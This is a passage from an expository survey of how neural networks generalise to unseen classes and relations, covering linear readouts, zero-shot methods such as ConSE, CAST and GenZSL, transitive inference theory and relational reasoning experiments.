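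One readout ranks above another if it separates every pair that the other does and at least one more. Among four classes from CIFAR-10, the cat–truck and cat–automobile readouts separated the same pairs. Both ranked above the dog–truck and dog–automobile readouts, which were therefore redundant. The order is partial because two readouts may each separate a pair that the other does not.

Each readout divides the classes into two groups, so separating n classes requires at least log₂(n) readouts. It requires at most one for each pair of classes, or n(n − 1)/2. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so it requires between 4 and 45 readouts, depending on how the encoder arranges the classes.

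Baena and colleagues also asked whether these counts predict the effect of further training. They took every set of four or six classes from CIFAR-10, 210 sets of each size, and fitted readouts to the pairs within each set, using an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. They counted how many of the 45 pairs these readouts separated, then fine-tuned the encoder on the same set and counted again. For ResNet-50, the two counts correlated at 0.76 for sets of four and 0.79 for sets of six. The first count predicted the results of a different network trained from scratch less well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.47.

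The readout trained on airplanes and birds separated the most other pairs of classes, and the one trained on dogs and cats separated the fewest. Baena and colleagues suggest that the boundary between dogs and cats depends on details specific to those two animals. Airplanes and birds often both appear against the sky, so a boundary between them may have to rely on broader differences between machines and animals, although the experiment did not test this. Training on two classes that are close together may therefore make it harder to learn a distinction that applies widely.

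Average results for single classes are a poor guide to the best combination. When the researchers averaged results over all the sets that contained each class, they found ships, trucks, birds, automobiles and airplanes the most promising for fine-tuning on six classes. The best set of six was bird, cat, deer, dog, horse and ship, which includes only two of those five. The best sets always mixed animals with at least one vehicle.

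The measure also had some success with new classes. In one test, a classifier had to distinguish two new classes given one labelled picture of each. On miniImageNet, a collection made for such tests, it was 94% accurate on the pairs that the measure ranked easiest and 86% accurate on those it ranked hardest. On a similar collection, tieredImageNet, the figures were 95% and 94%. The hard pairs included lions and buses, apparently because both often appeared against grass, so classes can be close in a representation without being related.

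These counts measure something weaker than success on BREEDS. The airplane and bird readout separates trucks from cats if it puts them on opposite sides, whichever side each is on, whereas a dog and cat readout that has to label bulldogs must put them on the dog side. The CIFAR-10 counts also include the training pairs, which make up 15 of the 45 pairs when training uses six classes.

### Which layers separate unseen classes best

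Experimenters usually test a network's last layer, but an earlier one may be more useful for unseen classes. Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, fine-tuned six pretrained networks on 15 classes and examined how each layer arranged five withheld classes. One test used everyday pictures from CIFAR-100 and withheld five kinds of flower. Another used Chinese characters, with each calligrapher as a class.

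Networks that were highly accurate on familiar classes did not always separate new ones well. On CIFAR-100, ViT was 97% accurate on familiar classes and Swin was 95% accurate. A linear readout fitted to labelled pictures of the flowers, using each network's best layer, scored 90% for ViT and 67% for Swin. During fine-tuning, the separation of new classes often stopped improving while accuracy on familiar ones kept rising, and in most networks separation fell at least once.

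The best depth varied between networks. ViT separated the new classes best less than a third of the way through its layers, whereas Swin did so only at the end. A network's best layer was usually the same for flowers and calligraphers, which suggests that the best layer depends more on the architecture than on the pictures. Five classes are a small sample, and the flowers may not have been entirely new. Dyballa and colleagues chose them because they believed that ImageNet, on which all six networks had trained, had no classes for flower species, but it does have one for daisies.

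A much larger survey found that the choice of layer matters most on difficult data. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted readouts at many places inside 15 image models and tested them on 18 data sets. With the encoder DINOv2, the usual readout at the end of the last layer was 59.6% accurate on doodles, and the best readout was 8.4 percentage points more accurate. On CIFAR-10, where the usual readout was already 99.0% accurate, the best one added 0.1 points. Across the data sets, the gain from using the best readout had a rank correlation of 0.87 with difficulty.

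Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a readout that is already 99% accurate can't gain more than one percentage point. Odonnat and colleagues also used the test scores to choose the best place in the network to read from, so the gains are upper limits. The best place was often in the last layer, just after the nonlinear function instead of at the layer's end. Always reading from there recovered 42% of the possible gain.

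Most of these readouts were fitted to labelled pictures from the test data, so their accuracy shows what information a layer contains, not whether a boundary learned from other pictures would work on them. In one experiment that did test this, Odonnat and colleagues fitted readouts to clean CIFAR-10 pictures and applied them to corrupted ones. As the corruption became more severe, the best readouts came from earlier layers.

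### When clusters and boundaries disagree

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, found that tight subclass clusters and good linear readouts do not always occur in the same layer. If nearness explained generalisation, a layer with tight subclass clusters should also be good for linear readouts. They trained networks on three of the BREEDS benchmarks with labels only for the broad classes, then grouped the pictures within each class by distance and compared the groups with the true subclasses. The training set included pictures of every subclass, so only the subclass labels were missing.

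In ResNet-50, the accuracy of a readout fitted to the subclass labels rose almost steadily from layer to layer, while cluster quality went up and down. The training objective could also affect the two measures differently. Earlier work had found that the standard classifier objective gave the best linear readouts on new data sets, but Nguyen and Kornblith got better clusters with several alternatives.

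To see how this can happen, suppose that two subclasses are 4 units apart along one coordinate and that pictures of each vary along 101 coordinates, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A readout that uses only the informative coordinate is wrong 2.3% of the time. But ordinary distance counts all 101 coordinates, so two pictures are typically 14.2 units apart if they belong to the same subclass and 14.8 if they don't, and grouping by distance works poorly. Swin's results on the flowers showed the same pattern. Its clusters had almost no relation to the true classes, scoring 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the readout was 67% accurate, well above the 20% expected from guessing.

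Nguyen and Kornblith also tested whether sharing a label is enough to bring subclasses together. They reassigned the subclasses of Entity-13 at random, so that each broad class contained unrelated things. The subclasses then formed much clearer clusters than under the natural grouping. A network can recognise similar-looking members of a class by the features they share, which blends their representations, but it apparently learns separate features for each subclass when the members have nothing visible in common. If so, training on "dog" would draw breeds together because they share visible features, not just because they share a label.

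Even in the natural groupings, the clusters varied between training runs. Clusters from networks with the same architecture and training data matched the true subclasses about equally well, but often put different pictures together. Chance therefore partly determines which pictures of dogs end up close to one another.

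## Recognising a class from its description and its neighbours

In the BREEDS experiments, a network could use only the picture to determine where a new breed belonged. In zero-shot learning, a classifier also receives a description of every class, as in the earlier example of zebras described as striped horses. It trains on pictures of some classes, called seen classes, and then has to recognise unseen classes, for which it had descriptions but no training pictures. The descriptions place each unseen class among the seen ones, so the encoder does not have to discover that relation.

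### Attributes as a link between classes

Early descriptions were lists of attributes, such as "striped" or "hoofed", that people filled in for each class. According to *Zero-Shot Learning*, the two most widely used methods that used these lists were direct and indirect attribute prediction.

Direct attribute prediction trains a separate classifier for each attribute. Given a new picture, it takes the probability of each attribute on a class's list, divides it by how common the attribute is, and multiplies the results. It then picks the class with the highest product. The method doesn't use nearness between classes. If it has learned stripes from tigers and hooves from horses, it can recognise a zebra however far zebras lie from both. It does need every attribute to occur in some seen class, which is the weak form of coverage from the first section.

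Recognising a class from its description also requires each attribute to look similar in every class that has it. Guo, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Element-Wise Representation and Reasoning in Zero-Shot Image Recognition*, give tails as a counterexample, since a horse's tail is hairy and straight and a pig's is smooth and curly. A tail detector trained on horses could easily miss a pig's tail.

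Indirect attribute prediction relies on neighbours. It first estimates how likely a picture is to show each seen class, then averages those classes' attributes using the probabilities as weights. If a picture gets 60% for horse and 40% for tiger, the animal in it is given a 60% probability of having hooves and a 40% probability of having stripes.

Both methods did worse than later ones such as ALE, which learn a single weight matrix W. The score for a picture x and a description d is xᵀWd, and training adjusts W until pictures of seen classes score highest with their own descriptions. These methods then use the same W to score pictures against the descriptions of unseen classes.

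### Mixing the vectors of familiar classes

Filling in attributes takes a lot of work. Norouzi, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings*, used word vectors instead, which a program computes from large amounts of text so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Their method, ConSE, needs no training beyond an ordinary classifier for the seen classes:

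1. The classifier gives the picture a probability for each seen class.
2. ConSE keeps the few most probable classes and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. It averages the word vectors of those classes, using the probabilities as weights.
4. It chooses the unseen class whose word vector has the highest cosine similarity to this average.

Such an average is called a convex combination because no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. In the researchers' example, the average for a picture that looks partly like a lion and partly like a tiger lies between the two words, probably close to "liger", their hybrid.

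Real word vectors have hundreds of coordinates with no obvious meaning. For illustration, suppose they have only three, which measure how horse-like, cat-like and striped something is. Horse is (1, 0, 0) and tiger is (0, 1, 1). A picture that gets 60% for horse and 40% for tiger has the mix (0.6, 0.4, 0.4). The table shows the cosine similarity between each name and the mix for three pictures of zebras.

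| Name | Vector | 60% horse, 40% tiger | 90% horse, 10% tiger | 98% horse, 2% tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (unseen) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.857 | 0.776 | 0.721 |
| Donkey (unseen) | (1, 0, 0.1) | 0.772 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| Leopard (unseen) | (0, 1, 0.3) | 0.604 | 0.137 | 0.025 |
| Horse (seen) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.728 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Tiger (seen) | (0, 1, 1) | 0.686 | 0.155 | 0.029 |

ConSE recognises the first zebra. In the second picture, perhaps taken from far away, the stripes are faint and the classifier gives "horse" 90%, so the nearest unseen name is "donkey". With these vectors, "zebra" wins only if the share for "tiger" exceeds about 32%. Training doesn't encourage the classifier to divide its answer like that, because every training picture belonged to just one seen class. The classifier learned to give "horse" as much of the total as possible when shown a horse, and it may do the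 same for an animal shaped like one.

Even so, the method works far better than guessing. Norouzi and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,000 classes and tested ConSE on 1,589 others. Its first answer was right 9.4% of the time, compared with about 0.06% for a random guess.

### The bias towards seen classes

That test allowed only the names of unseen classes as answers. When the 1,000 training classes were also allowed, accuracy on the unseen classes fell from 9.4% to 0.3%.

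The last column of the table shows why. A confident classifier puts the mix almost exactly on the vector for "horse", so no other name's vector can be closer. If ConSE kept only the most probable class, the mix would be that class's vector, and it would always predict a seen class.

Researchers call the version in which all classes compete generalised zero-shot learning. They measure accuracy separately on pictures of seen classes (S) and unseen classes (U), then combine the two in the harmonic mean:

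H = 2SU/(S + U)

Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, reran ConSE on AWA2, a set of animal pictures with 40 seen and 10 unseen classes. Its accuracy was 96.1% on seen classes and 3.0% on unseen ones. An ordinary average of almost 50% would hide this bias towards seen classes, but the harmonic mean, H, is only 5.7%.

ConSE is an extreme case of a general bias towards seen classes. Guo and colleagues attribute this bias to the lack of pictures of unseen classes. A method learns to match pictures to descriptions using only seen classes, so it tends to match a new animal to the description of a familiar one. CLIP made a similar mistake when it misclassified sketches of withheld classes as classes whose sketches it had been trained on.

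Some of the bias comes from differences in scale. When a classifier learns its weights for seen classes from pictures but gets those for unseen classes from a formula, the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Heyden and colleagues therefore convert each set into probabilities separately and choose the class with the highest probability in either set. This adjustment favours the set with fewer classes, because a high probability is easier to reach among 10 options than among 40.

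### Adding and subtracting classes

CAST, the method that Heyden and colleagues propose, adds new classes to a finished classifier without any pictures of them. The classifier's readout has a list of weights w for each seen class. CLIP's text encoder turns the description of each class into a vector z, scaled to length 1. CAST looks for a matrix P that turns the descriptions of seen classes into their weights, by minimising

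Σ‖Pz − w‖² + λ‖P‖²

The sum runs over the seen classes, and λ sets a penalty that keeps P from relying on directions with little evidence. A formula gives the best P directly. The weights for an unseen class are P times the vector for its description.

With a little algebra, one can rewrite these weights as a sum of the seen classes' weights, each multiplied by a number that depends only on the similarities between descriptions. So CAST also builds a new class out of familiar ones, but unlike ConSE it can subtract. Suppose that lions, at (0, 1, 0), are among the seen classes in the invented example. Then

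zebra = horse + tiger − lion

CAST can subtract the lion from the tiger, which leaves only the stripes, and add them to the horse. ConSE can only take convex combinations of the seen animals, so adding any tiger also makes the result more cat-like. No convex combination of the three has a cosine similarity to "zebra" above 0.87.

The subtraction works only if the step from lion to tiger matches the step from horse to zebra, both in the descriptions and in the classifier's weights. If the steps match only in the descriptions, the sum gives the right description but the wrong weights.

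CAST also cannot use a feature that is missing from every seen class. If there are no tigers among the seen classes, no combination of horses and lions contains stripes, so P has no effect on that part of the zebra's description. The weights for "zebra", "horse" and "donkey" then all point in the same direction. Heyden and colleagues measure the missing part as ρ, the length of what remains of a description after removing everything a weighted sum of seen descriptions can reproduce. It runs from 0 to 1, and is 0.71 for the zebra when tigers are not among the seen classes.

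They also derive a bound on the error in the new weights. The bound grows with ρ, with the mismatch between the classifier's weights and its class means, and with how poorly a linear map predicts the class means from the descriptions. The derivation assumes that the map that works for seen classes also works for unseen ones, apart from an error proportional to ρ. The bound therefore describes what follows if the differences are parallel, but only experiments can show whether they are.

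On AWA2, the predicted weights for dolphins, bobcats, giraffes and seals, which all had ρ near zero, were close to those of a classifier retrained with images of these animals. Blue whales had the highest ρ and the largest error. Average accuracy also fell as average ρ rose across four image datasets, but four is a small sample and the datasets differ in other ways.

The next table gives percentage accuracy when the model chooses among all classes, seen and unseen. CUB contains 200 kinds of bird, 50 of them unseen. ICIS is an earlier method that learns to turn descriptions into weights through ordinary training instead of a formula.

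| Method | AWA2 seen | AWA2 unseen | AWA2 H | CUB seen | CUB unseen | CUB H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSE | 96.1 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 88.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| ICIS | 93.3 | 35.6 | 51.6 | 73.7 | 45.8 | 56.5 |
| CAST | 89.6 | 46.2 | 60.9 | 85.2 | 32.4 | 46.9 |
| CLIP on its own | 41.9 | 61.3 | 49.8 | 35.4 | 43.1 | 38.9 |

CAST did better than ICIS on animals and worse on birds. Even when it could choose only among the unseen classes, most versions of CAST scored 60% to 80% on the animals but only 22% to 36% on the birds. The birds resemble one another more than the animals do, so the birds should have been easier if closeness to seen classes were enough. According to Heyden and colleagues, accuracy was lower on birds because the broad properties that separate a giraffe from a walrus occur in many seen animals, while the fine details that separate two birds often occur in no seen bird. But CUB,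 the bird dataset, also has five times as many unseen classes to choose from, which would lower accuracy anyway.

On AWA2, the descriptions were about as useful as two labelled pictures of each unseen class. Accuracy varied by up to about 8 points across eight wordings of the descriptions.

### Turning neighbours into examples

Another approach is to invent examples of the unseen class and then train a classifier in the usual way. *GenZSL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes these examples from CLIP's representations of pictures of similar seen classes, and describes each class only by CLIP's vector for its name.

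The name vectors of different birds have an average similarity of 0.57, so GenZSL removes the main direction they share, which brings the average close to zero. For each target class, it then finds the two seen classes with the most similar name vectors and mixes their representations, 80% from the nearest and 20% from the second nearest. A small network has to turn this mix and the target's name into a representation of the target class.

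During training, the network is trained to turn one seen class into another, so the researchers can compare its output with real pictures. It then generates 5,000 artificial examples for each unseen animal in AWA2 and 1,600 for each unseen bird in CUB. The researchers train an ordinary classifier on these and the real examples of seen classes. H was 87.4% on AWA2 and 57.4% on CUB.

Chen and colleagues also tested the method with individual parts removed. Removing the selection of similar classes lowered H by only 2.1 points on AWA2 and 1.5 on CUB. Removing the comparison between the network's output and real pictures of the target lowered it by 33.5 and 31.2 points. Choosing similar classes to start from therefore mattered far less than learning how to get from one class to another. Neighbours are useful here because the network can learn from them how a change of name corresponds to a change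 of appearance, and it can learn some of this from classes that are not especially close.

### When comparison reveals the parts

GenZSL and CAST both need a description of the new class. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) examine theoretically whether a model could instead work out the relevant properties by comparing classes. They assume that hidden concepts produce each picture and that each class affects only some of those concepts. In their example, the class "shark" involves being a predator, having a sleek body and living in the ocean, while "turtle" involves having a shell and living in the ocean.

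Comparing two classes can provably separate what is special to each from everything in the other, if the model reproduces the range of pictures in each class exactly, uses no more links between classes and concepts than the true process has, and learns from data that vary enough. Given sharks and turtles, such a model must represent the turtle's shell separately from all the shark's concepts. To separate "predator" from "sleek body", it would need another class that has only one of them, because sharks have both and turtles have neither. If the classes are varied enough, the model can recover every concept that depends on class, though not the concepts' order or scale. By this account, close relatives that all share the same combination of properties would make a poor training set, however near they were to the new class.

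*From Comparison to Composition* (2025) proves that a model can identify both the hidden concepts and the unseen classes under two conditions. The first, sufficient contrast, is that the seen classes differ enough from one another to reveal the concepts. The second, independent support separation, concerns the range of values, or support, that each concept has in different classes.

The paper tests a model built on these assumptions in on-the-fly category discovery. *Learning through Creation* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a task in which a system trains with labels for known classes only, then has to recognise those classes while also discovering new categories as their pictures arrive. The model improved average accuracy by 3.8% over the best earlier methods on collections of closely related classes. This gain is encouraging for the approach, but it doesn't establish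 that real photographs meet the two conditions. The task also differs from recognising a zebra by name, because the system receives no descriptions of the new categories.

### Whether the encoder already knew the classes

GenZSL's results depend on CLIP, whose training data from the web probably included the "unseen" birds. Chen and colleagues found that CLIP on its own did about equally well on both groups, recognising 54.8% of the seen birds and 55.2% of the unseen ones. GenZSL scored 61.9% on the seen birds and 53.5% on the unseen ones, so it improved on CLIP only for the classes for which it had labelled pictures.

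The encoder does not explain everything, however, because f-VAEGAN, an older method that generates examples from random noise, recognised only 22.5% of the unseen birds when it used CLIP's representations and name vectors. It evidently lost much of CLIP's existing ability because it was biased towards seen classes. GenZSL avoided most of that loss, which is useful but different from learning to recognise a new bird from its relatives.

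CAST's image classifiers are less likely to have seen the test classes in training. They come from a standard library of models, mostly trained on ImageNet, and Heyden and colleagues used test classes that Xian and colleagues had chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet. But the descriptions still pass through CLIP's text encoder, whose vector for "blue whale" may already reflect what blue whales look like. CLIP on its own recognised more of the unseen animals than CAST did, 61.3% against 46.2%, but did much worse on the seen ones.

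When Heyden and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder with a small one trained on AWA2's own list of attributes, accuracy on unseen animals fell by about 11 points from roughly 70%. Most of the success therefore seems not to require CLIP's earlier exposure to the animals, although people who knew what the animals were like still had to supply the attributes.

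## Experiments on learning relations instead of resemblances

A description of zebras can help a network recognise them because zebras share stripes with tigers and hooves with horses. But a relation such as "longer than" can hold between things that have little else in common. Someone who has never compared a bridge with a spoon still knows which is longer. A network that learned such relations could apply them to new pairs of things that do not resemble each other.

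The classic test of learning relations is transitive inference. The learner trains on neighbouring pairs from a hidden order (A > B, B > C and so on up to F > G) and is then tested on pairs it never saw, such as B and D. Every item occurs in training, so only the pair is unseen. Pairs that include A or G are a weak test, because A always wins in training and G always loses. B and D each win one training pair and lose another, so counting wins does not help.

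### How ranks give the right answer

Suppose each item has its own input, which shares no features with the others, and a model gives each item a number r. To compare two items, the model subtracts the second item's number from the first's, and a positive result means the first ranks higher. If the target is 1 for every neighbouring pair, each item's number must be 1 more than the next item's. The numbers could run from 6 to 0 or from 103 to 97, but the usual training methods find the solution with the smallest weights, which runs from 3 for A to −3 for G.

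B then has a value of 2 and D has 0, so the model ranks B above D by a margin of 2, although it never trained on that pair. The margin is only 1 for the trained pairs, and it is 6 for A and G. Random noise is less likely to reverse a large margin, so distant pairs are easier than close ones. Psychologists call this the symbolic distance effect and have found it in people and many other animals. *Transitive reasoning as linear classification* (Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues, 2026) takes the same minimal approach, using least squares to fit a linear classifier to the pairs.

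Kernel models failed to generalise on the matching task because they could only add up values for separate parts. For an ordering, adding up values is enough. But most representations also encode whole pairs, which lets a model memorise them without ranking anything. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, proved that a single number, the conjunctivity factor, determines how such a model behaves. It depends on S, the measure of similarity from the formula for the memorisation leak, here applied to two pairs that share one item in the same position:

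κ = 1 − 2S

So κ runs from 0, when the representation encodes only the separate items, to 1, when it encodes only whole pairs. A network with one hidden ReLU layer has a κ of about 0.15. For a model that fits the seven-item training pairs exactly, the rank of the item in position j is

r = sinh((4 − j)λ) / (sinh 4λ − sinh 3λ), with cosh λ = 1/(1 − κ)

| κ | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
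| 0 (limit) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0 | −0.26 | −0.62 | −1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.37 |

The order is correct in every row and for any κ below 1, but the margins shrink. At κ = 0.15, the margin between B and D is 0.62 instead of 2, while the trained pairs still get exactly 1 because a memorised term makes up the difference. The ranks bunch together in the middle, so A and C are easier to tell apart (0.93) than C and E (0.53), even though both pairs are two places apart. People and animals also do better near the ends of a list.

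The similarity that matters in this theory is between pairs that share an item. The items themselves can be completely unlike one another.

Larger networks behave in much the same way. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, only on neighbouring pairs. The transformers did better than chance at every distance and showed both the distance effect and the advantage for end items, but no clear advantage for trained pairs. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* found that the representations of the items came to lie almost on a line, in the right order. Learning the relation had therefore brought items that were close in the order close together in the network's representations.

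Networks whose representations change a lot during training generalise better on some relations and worse on others. Lippl and colleagues found that such networks generalise poorly on transitive inference, because they develop a local code that lacks transitivity. On the matching task, however, Lippl and Stachenfeld found that only such networks succeeded.

### An order with one exception

Real rankings often have exceptions. In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026), a model learns the neighbouring pairs in a ranking of nine items, from A (highest) to I (lowest), plus one comparison that contradicts the ranking, F > D. This creates a loop in which D beats E, E beats F and F beats D, as in rock-paper-scissors. The model should memorise this loop and still rank the items outside it correctly, including C above G.

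No set of ranks can represent a loop. The table shows the ranks the theory gives for a model with no penalty on large weights.

| κ | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.15 | −0.55 | −1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

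With κ at 0, the model ranks everything outside the loop correctly but can't learn the loop. With κ above 0, it memorises the loop, but the ranks inside it run backwards. Training favours small weights, and ranks near zero need smaller weights, so A, B and C move down, G, H and I move up, and memorised terms correct the loop. At κ = 0.15, C is still 0.30 above G. When κ exceeds about one third, C falls below G, so the exception causes an error on a pair it does not involve. Comparisons among A, B and C, or among G, H and I, stay correct for any κ below 1.

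A penalty on large weights, which often helps models generalise to similar data, makes the error on C and G more likely. Lengthening the ordered sections does too, but lengthening the loop has much less effect.

Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned four small language models, from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 families, on questions about which of two sports teams or poker hands would win. When the order had no exception, the models generalised to new pairs. When it had one, they were reliably better than chance within each ordered section but inconsistent across the loop, where some made systematic errors. When the researchers trained only the readout, increasing the penalty eventually pushed accuracy on the pair C and G below chance, but accuracy on the pair A and C never fell below chance.

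These results fit the theory well, including its less obvious predictions. But the theory treats all items as equally alike, so it does not account for what the models had already learned. In most cases without an exception, the models did better on real poker rankings than on reversed ones. What a learner should infer after seeing an exception is also debatable. Cheng and Lippl checked this against poker odds, which contain such loops, and found that ranking C above G would usually be right.

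### Comparing ranks or reasoning through the steps

A learner can also compare B with D without ranks, by combining B > C with C > D. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, call the use of stored ranks geometric inference and the step-by-step method algebraic inference. Geometric inference gives an immediate answer, but only for items whose order the learner already knows, while algebraic inference works for an order the learner has just been told.

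How distance affects accuracy can reveal which method a learner uses. Geometric inference should be more accurate for distant pairs, because ranks that are far apart are easier to distinguish. Algebraic inference should be less accurate for them, because it takes more steps and so has more chances for a mistake.

Russin and colleagues had 40 people learn a ranking of seven pictures from 100 comparisons of neighbours in the ranking. In one test, people compared the same pictures without useful clues on the screen. In the other, they compared new pictures while the screen showed which of each neighbouring pair ranked higher. As the distance between two pictures in the ranking grew, accuracy rose for the learned pictures and fell for the new ones. People also took longer over distant pairs when the pictures were new, but not when they had learned them.

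Small transformers showed the same reversal in accuracy after the researchers trained them first to write out reasoning steps for many different orders, and then on neighbouring pairs from a single order. Large language models took a test of stored knowledge, which used facts such as countries' populations, and a test of reasoning, which used invented heights for people with common names. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance on the knowledge test and fell with distance on the reasoning test.

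Interventions on the networks provide stronger evidence that the two methods are separate. When the researchers erased the direction that encoded rank in the small transformers, accuracy on familiar orders dropped substantially, but answers reached through reasoning were largely unaffected. They then disabled two attention heads per network that had been retrieving the relevant comparisons from the text. This sharply reduced accuracy after reasoning but left direct answers about familiar orders unchanged. The language model Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern when they disabled 32 of its 4,096 heads.

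Stored ranks can also reduce accuracy when they conflict with the comparisons a model is given. The researchers gave language models lists of comparisons that either matched the real order or reversed it, and told them to rely only on the list. Without writing out reasoning steps, the models were more accurate on the matching lists in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. Writing out the steps improved accuracy on the reversed lists in 98 of the 110.

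A network can learn to reason about new orders of items without training on every order, but it needs practice with many of them. Russin and colleagues trained transformers on 100 orders of the same items and varied how often each order occurred. When a few orders dominated, the networks did well on those but poorly on new ones. When all the orders were about equally common, the reverse was true. Over a wide range in between, the same network could do well on both.

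In *Complementary Structure-Learning Neural Networks for Relational Reasoning* (Russin, Zolfaghar and colleagues, 2021), networks learned the positions of 16 faces on a hidden grid of popularity and competence. One network learned slowly and came to represent the faces as a nearly flat map. Another was first trained on other arrangements of the grid, then stored individual comparisons and retrieved them when needed. Both networks got every unseen test pair right.

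*Boule or Baguette?* (2026), however, used orders that split into several branches and tested pairs whose items were farther apart than those in any training pair. The accuracy of direct answers fell quickly as the number of branches grew, while networks that wrote out their reasoning remained highly accurate.

The tests with new orders still used familiar kinds of item. The language models' training data had included the names, and the small transformers seem to have been trained on the items in other orders. The tests therefore show that a network can apply a relation to new pairs and new orders, but they don't show that it can apply one to an item it has never before received as input.

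### Recognising unseen rules in rows of shapes

Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, withheld whole rules from training. Their test, SimplifiedRPM, is based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. Each row has three panels of simple shapes and follows one of 40 rules, which combine a relation with an attribute. For example, the shape may stay constant while the number of objects varies.

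The researchers trained a network to name the rule that a row followed, using rows from 35 of the 40 rules. To test it on the other five, they gave it a sample row and two more rows, only one of which followed the sample's rule. They took the network's answer to be the row whose representation was closer to the sample's. Guessing between the two rows would be right half the time.

The researchers compared four architectures: two image networks (ResNet-50 and ViT); WReN, which compares panels in pairs; and SCL, which applies the same relational module to different attributes. All four did better than chance on the unseen rules. SCL made the fewest errors, followed by ViT. The researchers also gave 13 pairs of rules to 25 people, who were wrong 27.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for SCL on the same pairs. The pairs that were harder for people also tended to be harder for SCL (a rank correlation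 of 0.62). But the people had probably seen similar rules before, whereas SCL had been trained from scratch without them.

Closeness decides every answer in this test, but it is closeness between two examples of the same unseen rule. An unseen rule need not be near any familiar one. Shang and colleagues predicted the error from the arrangement of the rows, using a formula from earlier work on recognising objects. Leaving out constants and minor terms,

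error ≈ Φ(−SNR), with SNR ∝ (signal + bias) / √(1/D + overlap)

Here Φ is the same function as in the geometry section, and the other terms are as follows:

- The signal is the squared distance between the mean representations of the two rules, relative to the spread of rows that follow the correct rule.
- The bias is positive if rows that follow the wrong rule are more spread out than rows that follow the correct one, and negative if they are less spread out.
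- D is roughly the number of directions in which rows that follow the correct rule vary.
- The overlap measures how much the rows vary along the line between the two means.

If there is no bias or overlap, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is proportional to the signal times √D, where D measures how many directions the variation is spread over. Spreading the same variation over four times as many directions therefore doubles the SNR. This helps because the network has only one sample to compare with. When rows vary in many directions, their quirks are less likely to line up and make the wrong row look close.

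The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones in all four architectures. Differences in signal best explained why some relations were easier than others. In SCL and ViT, for example, rules in which an attribute steadily increases or decreases had the highest signal and the lowest error. D did not vary consistently with the error, and the overlap did not differ significantly between types of relation.

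During training, the signal rose as D fell. Shang and colleagues found that the representations of unseen rules increasingly moved into the few directions the network used for the 35 training rules. The network was evidently using features it had learned for old rules to tell new ones apart. CAST has a similar limit, since it can build a new animal only from features of familiar animals.

The researchers also trained SCL to maximise SNR between the training rules. This gave an error of 16.2% on unseen rules, compared with 22.7% for a standard method that gathers each rule's examples around their average. But it was not significantly better than ordinary classification training, so the formula is more useful for explaining errors than for reducing them.

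Learning a rule well did not guarantee that its relation would carry over to another attribute. When the rules were in training, the networks classified rows with arithmetic rules more accurately than rows with logical rules, but this order reversed for ResNet-50, WReN and ViT when the rules were unseen. The unseen rules were probably new combinations of familiar parts. A network that had not trained on "constant shape" could still have trained on "constant number" and other rules about shape.

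### Whether generalisation requires shared features

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 1998 and 2001 that standard networks can't generalise to a feature that was never active in training. The usual training method changes each connection in proportion to the activity of its input. If an input is always zero, the connections from it never change, whatever the network learns elsewhere. Marcus called this training independence.

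In one of his examples, the learner has to copy five-digit binary numbers. It trains only on even numbers, which end in 0, and is tested on odd numbers, which end in 1. People usually copy the odd numbers without difficulty. Mitchell and Bowers (2021) confirmed in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* that a standard network learns the even numbers perfectly but copies only 12% of the odd ones correctly.

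They then kept the training data the same but used the same connection weights at every digit position, as image networks do to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. What the network learned about copying a 1 in the other positions now applied to the last position too, and it copied every odd number correctly. Both figures are averages over 100 runs.

In another of Marcus's tasks, a network learns to distinguish sequences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", from sequences with the pattern ABB, such as "ga ti ti". It then has to classify sequences of entirely new words, such as "wo fe wo". Marcus and colleagues had found evidence that seven-month-old infants can recognise such patterns in new words. Mitchell and Bowers gave each word its own input, so the new words shared no features with the old ones. A standard network scored 45%, about the same as guessing.

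Their alternative gave each word a code for the positions in which it occurred, so in "wo fe wo", "wo" has the code 101 and "fe" has 010. The network applied the same weights to every word's code and kept the highest result for each pattern. Any word with the code 101 is evidence for ABA, so the network classified all the new sequences correctly. Replacing one word with another did not affect its answer, a property that Mitchell and Bowers call symmetry under substitution.

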